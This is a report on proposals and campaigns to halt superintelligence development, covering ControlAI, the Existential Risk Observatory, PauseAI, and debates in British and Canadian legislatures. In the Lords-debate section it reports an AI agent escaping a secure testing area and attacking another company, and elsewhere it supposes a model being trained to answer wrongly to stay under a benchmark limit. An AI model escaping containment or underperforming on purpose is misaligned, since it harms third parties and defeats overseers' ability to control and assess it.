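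In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, which concentrated on compulsory testing. It is the newest text listed in the group's *Model Legislation*, and it is unclear whether the group is still active. Two of the Center's ideas reappeared in 2026 in drafts by others. ControlAI's British amendment would give ministers emergency powers over data centres, and the US bill to ban superintelligence would create a federal department for AI. The resemblance does not prove that either draft borrowed from the Center.

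### A 20-year delay

In October 2024 Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for avoiding extinction. It has three phases. In the first, new safety measures would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, governments would build international institutions strong enough to withstand rogue developers and rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and engineer powerful AI that stays under human control.

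The plan goes further than the earlier treaties by addressing the purpose of a halt. A fixed cap gives researchers time, but this only helps if they spend it learning to build AI safely and the agreement lasts long enough for them to finish. Twenty years is a long time for rival governments to keep such an agreement, so the plan devotes a whole phase to stability.

*A Narrow Path* is also less ready for use than the texts of 2023. It consists of proposals for policymakers, which a foreign ministry would still have to turn into treaty articles and a legislator into clauses of a bill. Its authors were also still looking for better ways to define what a law should restrict. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they preferred compute to the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) because compute is easier to monitor, and they planned further work on measures based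 on training data.

In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast about the plan, Miotti discussed the dangers of AI that improves itself. That concern is a reason to restrict particular abilities and lines of research, not only the size of training runs. ControlAI took this approach in its 2026 UK bill, which deals with the "precursors" of superintelligence.

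### A halt that starts only when danger appears

The Existential Risk Observatory thought an immediate pause was too much to ask of governments, so in November 2024 it proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *TIME*. Countries would sign immediately and agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once humans came too close to losing control of AI. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which are promises to act if a system shows a specified dangerous ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers had recommended such commitments in *Science*.

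The Observatory included the condition so that a treaty signed in advance would cover two possibilities. The missing pieces of human-level AI might take a long time to arrive, and existing systems could do a lot of good in the meantime. Or one breakthrough might bring such AI within months, which would leave no time to negotiate.

Signing would not have forced any company to stop anything at first, because the Observatory judged all the AI of 2024 to be far below the danger level. Governments worried about the danger could sign, and so could those that thought it imaginary, since they would expect the halt never to begin. The United States and China would both have to take part. The Observatory expected them to check on each other because neither would want the other to build something uncontrollable.

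The treaty leaves the hardest question, how close is too close, to the AI safety institutes, which have experience of testing models and, unlike the companies, no product to sell. The Observatory suggested that a laboratory could go on developing general-purpose AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), which it described as the level of risk society accepts from nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites a different nuclear figure, the American regulator's goal of keeping the risk of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year.

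Nobody knows how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI with anything like that precision. Engineers can estimate the failure rates of pumps and valves and have decades of experience with reactors, but no comparable record exists for a kind of AI that nobody has built. A laboratory could reach almost any figure by choosing convenient assumptions.

In their paper, Scholefield and colleagues turned the proposal into a list of provisions. The safety institutes would set a compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Public testers with access to a model's inner workings would examine models above the threshold at intervals during development. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. An international laboratory would not be exempt, which departs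 from TAISC and from the consortium that Miotti proposed in *Taking control*.

The trigger for a pause also changed. In the first version, a general danger level would halt all potentially unsafe training in every member country. In the paper, the institutes judge models one at a time, and governments pause development of any that pose an unacceptable risk. This is easier to administer, but one company's model could continue while a very similar one was paused.

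The paper does not settle what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it is likely to be in most real cases. One sentence requires developers to convince the institutes that a model is not unacceptably risky, which would stop development when there is doubt. The next provides for a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let development continue despite the doubt. Scholefield and colleagues describe testing as an immature science, in which a small change to the wording of a question can alter the result. They quote Britain's institute as accepting that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

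Choosing who judges the models is also difficult, because some tests require access to a model's most closely guarded details, and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models and have to trust the other side's results. China had no official national institute in early 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. An institute could also face heavy pressure from its own government, because the model that triggered the halt would probably be the most valuable one in the country.

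A conditional promise is easier to sign because it postpones the most contentious decision, but the parties would then have to make that decision when the stakes were higher and there was less time to argue. An immediate cap requires the parties to accept the whole burden at the start, but an inspector only has to measure compute, not judge how dangerous a model is.

Some researchers doubt that either kind of treaty is achievable soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite several who would strengthen voluntary standards and existing bodies, because the great powers are rivals and ratification is slow. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favour a framework convention, in which states agree on broad aims first and negotiate detailed protocols later, as they did on climate change. Scholefield and colleagues chose a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders, which is a good reason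 to want one but does not make it more likely. They conceded that the public and policymakers might respond only after concrete harm, and recommended that governments require companies to report AI incidents.

No government has proposed the conditional treaty. MIRI's draft, published later in 2025, returned to a ban that would apply from the start.

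## ControlAI's pledge campaign in Britain, Canada and Germany, December 2024 to summer 2026

No government took up the treaty drafts of 2023 and 2024. ControlAI believed that most legislators had never heard the argument for a halt, and in late 2024 its staff began presenting it to British parliamentarians one at a time. They asked each to sign a short statement, hoping that the signatories would later raise the subject in Parliament. The group has since tried the same approach in Canada and Germany.

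### From a cold email to an amendment

ControlAI first emails a parliamentarian, who has probably never heard of the group. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with the British Parliament, began by looking for members with a known interest in AI, but found this slow and started writing to many more. Parliamentarians receive more email than they can read, so the advisers keep sending reminders. García Martínez recalled in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that nobody had been angry about the reminders and some people had been grateful.

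Parliamentarians who accept get a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two members of ControlAI's staff. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so few offices have anyone who can study the subject. Several MPs said technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

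The advisers first show the parliamentarian a 2023 statement in which leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and let them read the list of names. They start with this because a lobbyist's own claim that AI could kill everyone carries little weight. Then they explain that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and so have a poor understanding of how the systems work. Some parliamentarians suspect the company bosses of exaggerating to attract investment. The advisers reply that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, left Google to speak about the dangers, and that some employees were willing to give up valuable shares to do the same.

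That is a fair answer to the accusation of hype, but it only shows that the experts are sincere. A parliamentarian who first hears the argument from one side is unlikely to learn how many other experts disagree, or why.

At the end of the meeting, the advisers ask the parliamentarian to sign and to name a colleague who might be interested. ControlAI lists the signatories on its website, many with photographs. It then asks them to act in Parliament, such as by putting a question to ministers, requesting a debate or proposing an amendment. García Martínez learned to mention these steps early, after one parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

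### What the signatories agreed to

The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." The second describes the benefits of specialised AI for science, growth and public services. The third reads, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The last says that Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems."

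Signatories therefore support binding regulation. They do not call for a ban on superintelligence, a treaty or any particular bill, and the statement sets no threshold or deadline and names no regulator. Its first sentence is true whatever the signatory thinks about extinction. The last sentence repeats a promise from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking ministers to keep their own party's promise.

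Even so, signing carried some risk. When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and their staff, they all said that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word. García Martínez thought a few early reactions were too little evidence to drop the central message, and the later signatures supported that decision.

ControlAI wants a ban and regards the statement as a first step towards one. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the advisers moved on to the case for a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the subject. Some signatories came to support a ban, but others have different priorities. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who is leading the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success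 would mean serious investment in British AI, guardrails, and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Someone could support all of these and still oppose a ban, so the September 2026 letter to the prime minister is a better guide than the statement to how many signatories want one.

### How many signed, and how often a briefing worked

The first ten or so signatures were the hardest because nobody wanted to go first. García Martínez says the number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. The total passed 85 in early November 2025 and reached 90 on 11 November, when the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith signed, according to ControlAI (2025). On 8 December, Booth (2025) reported in *Scores of parliamentarians push for curbs on most powerful AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed,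 including a former AI minister and a former defence secretary.

By 5 May 2026, 125 UK legislators had backed the campaign. According to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debating how to do the most good, 93 of them sat in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and had no vote at Westminster. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count, so some of the 32 may no longer hold a seat.

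On these figures, about 46 MPs (7% of the Commons) had signed, fewer than half the number needed to close a Friday debate on a private member's bill.

ControlAI gained signatories more slowly after early December, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". At least 15 parliamentarians signed in the five weeks before 8 December, and roughly 25 in the five months after it. Ahmed was still reporting "more than 125" on 30 July, but that may have been an old figure. ControlAI's staff spent part of 2026 on an amendment and a bill, which may explain the slowdown. The most sympathetic parliamentarians may also have already signed.

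ControlAI says that about half of the British politicians it briefs (48.5% in the evaluation) go on to support its campaign. The figure excludes anyone who signed by email or already supported the campaign before their meeting. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a briefing, but it also leaves out everyone who ignored or declined the invitation. Politicians who accept a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI are probably easier to persuade than those who don't, so ControlAI could not expect to win over half of Parliament by briefing all of it.

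According to the evaluation, the 125 signatories came from more than 160 meetings. But at the conversion rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings, each with a different politician who had not yet signed, would have produced only about 78 signatures. Unless many of the meetings included several politicians, roughly 45 people must have signed without being persuaded at a briefing. The evaluation estimates that emails from constituents account for only five to ten signatures. Most of the rest may have signed because a colleague had, which would fit García Martínez's description of support spreading from one parliamentarian to another.

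The share of briefed people who signed has also risen since May 2025, when it stood at one in three after more than 70 briefings. By 2026 the advisers had improved their pitch, and a long list of signatories made signing feel safer. But more of the later meetings came through introductions, and supporters tend to introduce colleagues they think will agree.

### An evaluation by allies

lgonza and the co-author set out to discover whether 125 signatures was a lot. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they could find. ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three advisers, no contacts in Parliament, no celebrity supporters and a subject that few people had heard of.

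The two authors are not independent of ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. They disclosed all of this and invited criticism. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. However, their evaluation gives figures only for staff, not money, so readers cannot use it to work out the cost of a signature or of a change in the law.

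The evaluation's comparison is less favourable to ControlAI when limited to MPs. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while two of the main campaigns it is compared with counted only MPs. The People's Pledge campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union, Zero Hour promotes the Climate and Nature Bill, and the Big Ask was the Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law. The table uses the evaluation's figures for signatures, time and staff, and the rates for MPs are calculated from them.

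| Campaign | Legislators a year | MPs a year | Staff working on Parliament | MPs a year per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | 35 | About 3 | 12 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 1–2 | 17–35 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour and at less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. The evaluation's figure for the Big Ask is too low because it spreads the signatures over the three and a half years it took to pass the Climate Change Act, although about 300 MPs had signed within a year of the campaign's launch. The evaluation measures ControlAI's rate from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests for signatures to September 2024. Counting from September would reduce ControlAI's rate from 94 a year to 75.

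The evaluation reasonably replies that these campaigns asked for easier things. Climate change was a familiar subject in 2005, Friends of the Earth had about 200,000 people writing letters, and signing a parliamentary motion requires almost nothing of an MP. It rates ControlAI's request as demanding and its subject as new. That is right about extinction but less convincing about regulation, which the governing party had promised. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned and its advisers showed to parliamentarians, 79% of the public wanted a British AI regulator. Three advisers still did well to get 125 politicians to sign a statement about extinction, but the result is less exceptional than the evaluation suggests.

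The paper is more cautious about what the signatures prove. It acknowledges that many campaigns win support but stall before changing the law, and that some parliamentarians might have reached the same view from the news. It also cannot establish whether the method works or ControlAI happens to be good at it. The eight other campaigns in the comparison were all well known and fairly successful, so the comparison does not show how many campaigns collected signatures and achieved nothing.

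Ministers met the AI industry or its supporters at least 530 times between late 2024 and the end of 2025, according to government records, and met ControlAI about once. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but nearly all its work has been with backbenchers and peers, who can embarrass a government but seldom pass a law against its wishes. Friends of the Earth got its climate law after the leaders of the opposition parties took up the idea. By the summer of 2026, no leader of a large British party had taken up ControlAI's ideas.

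### Two debates in the House of Lords

The campaign's first substantial results in Parliament were two short debates in January 2026. In debates of this kind, which cannot end in a vote, a peer asks the government a question, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies.

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January by thanking ControlAI for helping to prepare his speech, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Nine of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister are on ControlAI's list of supporters, and several repeated points from its briefings. Baroness Kidron, however, was mainly worried about Britain's dependence on American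 technology companies. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, wanted an agreed international definition of human-level AI and did not ask for a ban.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted none of Fairfax's three requests. He said existing regulators should control most AI at the point where people use it. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had examined more than 30 advanced models, and ministers were putting up to £15 million into research on keeping AI under control. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this approach let the developers of general-purpose AI escape regulation. Leong answered that the government was still deciding at which level to regulate. He later told Kidron that he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one bill.

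Clement-Jones had identified the weak point in the government's position. Regulating how AI is used is a good way to deal with a biased recruitment tool or an unreliable medical one, but it does nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control before anyone has started using it. According to Ahmed, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had got out of a secure area during testing and attacked another company.

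The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked what plans the government had to propose one. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and that nearly every country had since joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cited the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed that scientists not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only about two days. Hunt thought Britain could again settle a rule before the technology arrived.

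Only four of the ten peers who spoke before the minister this time are on ControlAI's list. Hansard (2026) records several kinds of doubt. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer with expertise in AI, had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute and believed nobody could enforce one. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and wanted the government to consult on whether to legally compel companies to open their models for testing. Lord Stevenson, from Labour, wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

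Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the most developed case against a moratorium. He argued that North Korea built nuclear weapons even though doing so takes enormous facilities that other countries can see. Superintelligence, he said, would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, and whoever built it first would probably dominate everyone else. He concluded that a one-sided moratorium would give the advantage to the worst people.

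Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so the objection to a one-sided halt did not apply. Markham was also wrong about resources at the time, because the most advanced systems still needed large data centres, but he will be right if the compute required falls far enough. Any treaty would have to be in force, with working inspections, before then.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, announced no plan for a moratorium. She repeated the government's policy of regulating how AI is used, said the government was prepared to take further action, and declined to speculate about legislation. In her view, Britain would be safest if it led the world in developing and using AI. ControlAI wants nearly the opposite, because it believes competition to lead is the main source of the danger.

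ControlAI's allies credit it with having "spearheaded" these debates. The thanks in the opening speeches support much of that claim, but Fairfax said he had been interested in the subject since his twenties and had spoken about it two years earlier. ControlAI probably gave him more precise demands and introduced many of his colleagues to the argument before he spoke.

García Martínez also mentions MPs asking about extinction in committees in December 2025. On 17 December two signatories, Lord Alton and Sir Desmond Swayne, were present when the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence, for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). There is no evidence that ControlAI arranged this. In March 2026 another signatory, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed the emergency shutdown amendment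 on which ControlAI had advised. By May a committee of backbenchers had approved a further debate on the risks of advanced AI.

### Hearings in Ottawa

The same demands reached the Canadian Parliament slightly earlier. In the autumn of 2025 the House of Commons committee on ethics and privacy began a study of AI and how to regulate it. On 26 November Malo Bourgon, the Canadian chief executive of MIRI, told the committee that Canada could not stop the race to superintelligence alone, because slowing down in one country would not prevent others from building it (Canadian House of Commons, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2025). He suggested that Canada start an international conversation about a halt, and that the committee summon the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath.

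The other witness that day, the privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain, cautioned the MPs that new technology does not always need new law and that hurried laws tend to be bad ones. His example was Canada's last attempt at an AI act, which never passed. Its final version had about 20 pages and at least 70 references to regulations that the government would write later. Guilmain was talking about ordinary AI regulation, but his warning applies equally to a ban on superintelligence, where drafters are even more tempted to leave the difficult definitions for later.

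Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour appeared before the Canadian House of Commons' ETHI committee on 1 December. *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025) lists them as executives of Conjecture, an AI safety company, but Leahy said he also advised ControlAI, and Alfour said he had helped found it. Leahy recommended that Canada recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause extinction, begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it, and prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil. Five weeks later Lord Fairfax put nearly the same three requests to the British government. ControlAI was already supplying legislators with wording they could use, although it had no bill before either parliament at the time.

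An MP named Hardy asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others did not. Alfour replied that stopping would not hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligence and any country that built one would endanger itself. This answer depends entirely on the claim about control, because a government that thinks its own engineers might control a superintelligence still has a strong reason to keep developing one.

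ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, says in a post that the group's work led to these hearings (Andrea, 2026). But Thériault, the MP who proposed the study, told the committee he did so because he had read a statement signed by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, which he said "blew me away". He then paraphrased the 2023 statement on extinction that ControlAI's advisers show at their briefings, so both accounts could be true.

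### The Canadian call for a treaty

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work with Bengio in Montreal, leads ControlAI's work in Canada. He briefed 34 legislators in February 2026, and ControlAI says it has briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. Its representatives have also testified to two Senate committees and to the Commons industry committee.

In June 2026, days before the Canadian government published its national AI strategy, ControlAI launched a pledge in Canada. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes much further than the British one. Signatories want their government to negotiate a "'trust but verify' regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". They are asking for both a ban and a treaty, but the statement does not say what inspectors would verify or what would happen to a country that cheated.

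More than 30 MPs and senators supported ControlAI's Canadian campaign statement, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Most did not sign individually, because Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats at the 2025 election. The fullest list of names, in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, has 15 others: three Liberal MPs, four Conservatives, one independent and seven senators. The support of a whole party is valuable, and ControlAI has nothing like it in Britain, but a signature on a party's behalf is little evidence of what each of its MPs thinks.

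In September Canada joined 19 other countries at the United Nations in calling for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Oversight is a much weaker demand than prohibition. Neville-Jones had predicted the American response in January.

### A quiet start in Germany

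ControlAI also has one staff member in Germany. Its American company is listed in the lobbying register of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The entry *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026) gives its aims as reducing the risks of powerful AI and building safety standards and oversight, and does not mention a ban.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany was unfinished, and ControlAI had adapted little of its wording to German politics. The text was hastily reused from the Canadian pledge and still contained trivial mistakes, such as the phrase "Canada should negotiate" and an invitation for members of the House of Lords to sign. It listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves.

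Miotti reported in March 2026 that ControlAI had briefed 279 legislators. More than 150 were in Britain and more than 100 were in Canada and Germany, where the combined count had been about 50 two months earlier. In the United States, the group had briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 congressional offices, by May, using the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee. It plans to open in every other G7 country.

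## What PauseAI asked legislators for, 2023 to mid-2026

PauseAI trains volunteers to write to their representatives and visit their offices to ask for an international pause on developing the most powerful AI. It prefers that legislators hear from voters, whereas ControlAI sends its own advisers. PauseAI has published its policy proposals on a web page and has left the drafting of treaty articles to others.

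### The proposal for a pause

In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) wanted governments to stop companies from training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A general-purpose model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt. The numerical thresholds were an improvement on the open letter of March 2023, which had also used GPT-4 as its limit but gave no way to measure it.

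A new agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would run the pause. Developers would need its approval to release any model, and to begin any training run above a set size, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. OpenAI passed that size in 2019 with GPT-2, and university groups now train models as large, so the agency would have to review many applications. PauseAI lists nine ways to detect secret training, including chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections of data centres and rewards for whistleblowers. It does not say which of them a treaty should require, or what would happen to a country that cheated.

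The pause would have no end date. Developers could train the restricted models only if somebody could guarantee their safety, and PauseAI accepts that this may never happen. A guarantee is a much stricter standard than the small annual risk that the Existential Risk Observatory was prepared to tolerate. The proposal also includes no test for the agency to use when deciding whether a developer had met this standard.

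PauseAI expects limits on compute to stop working eventually, because training gets cheaper every year and a superintelligence might one day need only a few thousand dollars of computing. It therefore suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting improvements in chips. These measures would be far more intrusive than the pause. In the United States, a ban on publishing such methods would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds.

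### How the proposal changed

In February 2025 PauseAI (2025) removed the references to GPT-4, which was nearly two years old, and asked for a "temporary" pause on the most powerful general systems. It replaced the comparison with GPT-4's abilities with a limit of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the limit had hardly moved, but a tester could now check it. However, a score is a poor legal limit because much smaller models were already close to it, and a developer could stay below it by training a model to give wrong answers.

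PauseAI also changed its proposal for how to reach a treaty. The 2024 version required every member of the United Nations to sign, which would have let any of them hold up the pause. The 2025 version called for a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. PauseAI still wanted support from all countries, but the 2025 version did not explain how negotiators could get it without giving each country a veto.

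In September 2025, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from the public statement that more than 700 people had signed. The word had been there for about seven months, and PauseAI cut it because some readers thought it implied that scientists would soon solve the problem. PauseAI regarded the change as a clarification and offered to remove the name of any signatory who disagreed.

By April 2026, PauseAI had made a larger change. It would give any sufficiently large coalition of countries a veto over the release of a superhuman AI, even a safe one, and over the values and instructions its developers gave it (PauseAI, 2026). The British chapter argues in *One year of PauseAI UK* that countries afraid of missing out on the benefits could hold out for a fair share, and that democracies could block a system that a dictatorship planned to use against its own people. The treaty drafts of 2023 offered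 smaller countries little reason to join, and the veto would give them one. But dictatorships could use the same veto against democracies, and PauseAI does not say how large a coalition would have to be.

PauseAI UK also expects the agency to take control of any superhuman AI before its release and to be able to use that AI to enforce the agreement. Any government would find it very hard to restrain an agency with that power, so the proposal needs rules on who can appoint and dismiss the agency's leaders.

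PauseAI has also become firmer that countries should pause together. Its 2024 and 2025 versions urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, though in its *Theory of Change* it did not expect any country to do so alone. By mid-2026 PauseAI described its demand as a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause". This better answers the fear that a pause would hand the lead to China.

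### What PauseAI US asked of Congress

PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, brought volunteers to Washington in April 2026 for a conference, a protest outside the Capitol and two days of meetings with congressional staff. A participant from MIRI, who attended in a personal capacity, described the group's requests in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. PauseAI US supplied no full text of its own for any of them.

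| Request | Who received it | Type of request |
|---|---|---|
| Support a global treaty halting the most advanced AI | All offices | Demand with no text |
| Speak publicly about the risk of extinction | All offices | Demand with no text |
| Support the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | All offices, as a compromise | Support for someone else's bill |
| Press for a vote on that act in the full Senate | Members of the Senate Commerce Committee | Support for someone else's bill |
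| Hold a hearing on extinction and a possible treaty | Members of committees on foreign affairs and China | Demand with no text |
| Hold a hearing on extinction and domestic regulation | Members of the commerce committees | Demand with no text |

A hearing doesn't require a bill, so a committee chair could have granted either of those requests quickly. The treaty was harder for Congress to deliver because the president negotiates treaties. Members could have introduced a short resolution urging the president to open talks, but the volunteers did not bring a draft.

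Connor Leahy, who had called for a similar agreement before the Canadian Parliament, advised the volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" because a treaty needs the Senate's approval. The MIRI participant thought this advice was sensible for an expert at a think tank but unnecessary for a worried constituent, and pointed out that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign. Presidents can make some international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, but their successors can usually abandon those agreements more easily.

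The Risk Evaluation Act was the only complete legal text among the requests. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test the most advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers would have to take part or pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill "an exciting step" with a handful of small problems.

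The act's tests could give officials evidence for a pause, but the act itself would not pause anything. Some people at the conference thought the bill was meant mainly to send a message, while others thought it was solid regulation. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and it had not moved further by June 2026.

The organising director, Felix De Simone, arranged meetings for at least 60 people. Volunteers who could not get an appointment left material at the office and asked for a contact. Nearly all the meetings in the participant's account were with staff, though one member of Congress, Veronica Escobar, briefly said hello between votes. The staff asked good questions, and one meeting produced a possible introduction to two more offices. The participant reported no promises from members to support a treaty, and said it was hard to tell how well the meetings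 had gone because congressional staff are polite to everyone. The participant visited only Democrats' offices, and Democrats had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled.

American volunteers had taken part in a more successful effort in 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. They and many others asked senators to remove the ban from a budget bill, and the Senate did so by 99 votes to one. PauseAI can claim little of the credit, because many state officials of both parties also opposed the ban. But the senators had a specific clause to vote on and a date for the vote, and the volunteers asking for a treaty in 2026 could offer neither.

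Even when volunteers have no bill to support, PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* advises them to make a specific request, such as asking a legislator to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it. This gives the volunteer a reason to follow up, but a legislator could agree to it and do almost nothing.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK had more success with a much smaller request. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before releasing them, and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in the assessment. The promises were voluntary and no country enforced them, as PauseAI acknowledges in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

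Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Nine days later a Google executive explained that the release was "experimental", although anyone could already use the model for free. The company published a short report on 16 April and added 17 pages of test results on 28 April. The longer version mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google also avoided a question from Fortune about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

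On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who had tested each model and when.

Sixty politicians had signed the letter when it was published, and 63 eventually did: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories came from many parties, and included all four Green MPs and all four Plaid Cymru MPs. Only three of the MPs were from Labour, the governing party and the only one that could have changed the law.

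Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outside testers. It also said that it had given Gemini 2.5 to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) only after releasing it to the public.

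That answer gave the signatories part of what they wanted, five months late. It also strengthened their complaint, because a government test after release cannot inform the decision to release. However, the companies had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google could argue that the commitments did not require the Institute to test first. In its own analysis, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the promise on risk assessment, but of explicitly breaking the promise to explain what part governments had played.

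A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. PauseAI UK suggests that the letter contributed. This is plausible, since Google had just been embarrassed on this point, but there is no direct evidence.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, noted that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish one for GPT-4.1. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the chapter had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. This choice made sense because a company with a large British office has more reason to care what British politicians think.

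Politicians find it easier to ask a company to keep a promise than to support a new law. They don't have to decide what a safe model is, because the company has already accepted a standard in writing. They can sign without opposing their party, finding time in Parliament, or accepting that AI might cause extinction, although this letter did mention that risk. The company can also hardly argue that its own promise was unreasonable.

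But such a request can achieve at most what the company originally promised. The Seoul commitments mainly concern assessment and disclosure, so Google could comply fully and still build a superintelligence. It could also change its policy later without legal penalty. Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for real regulation.

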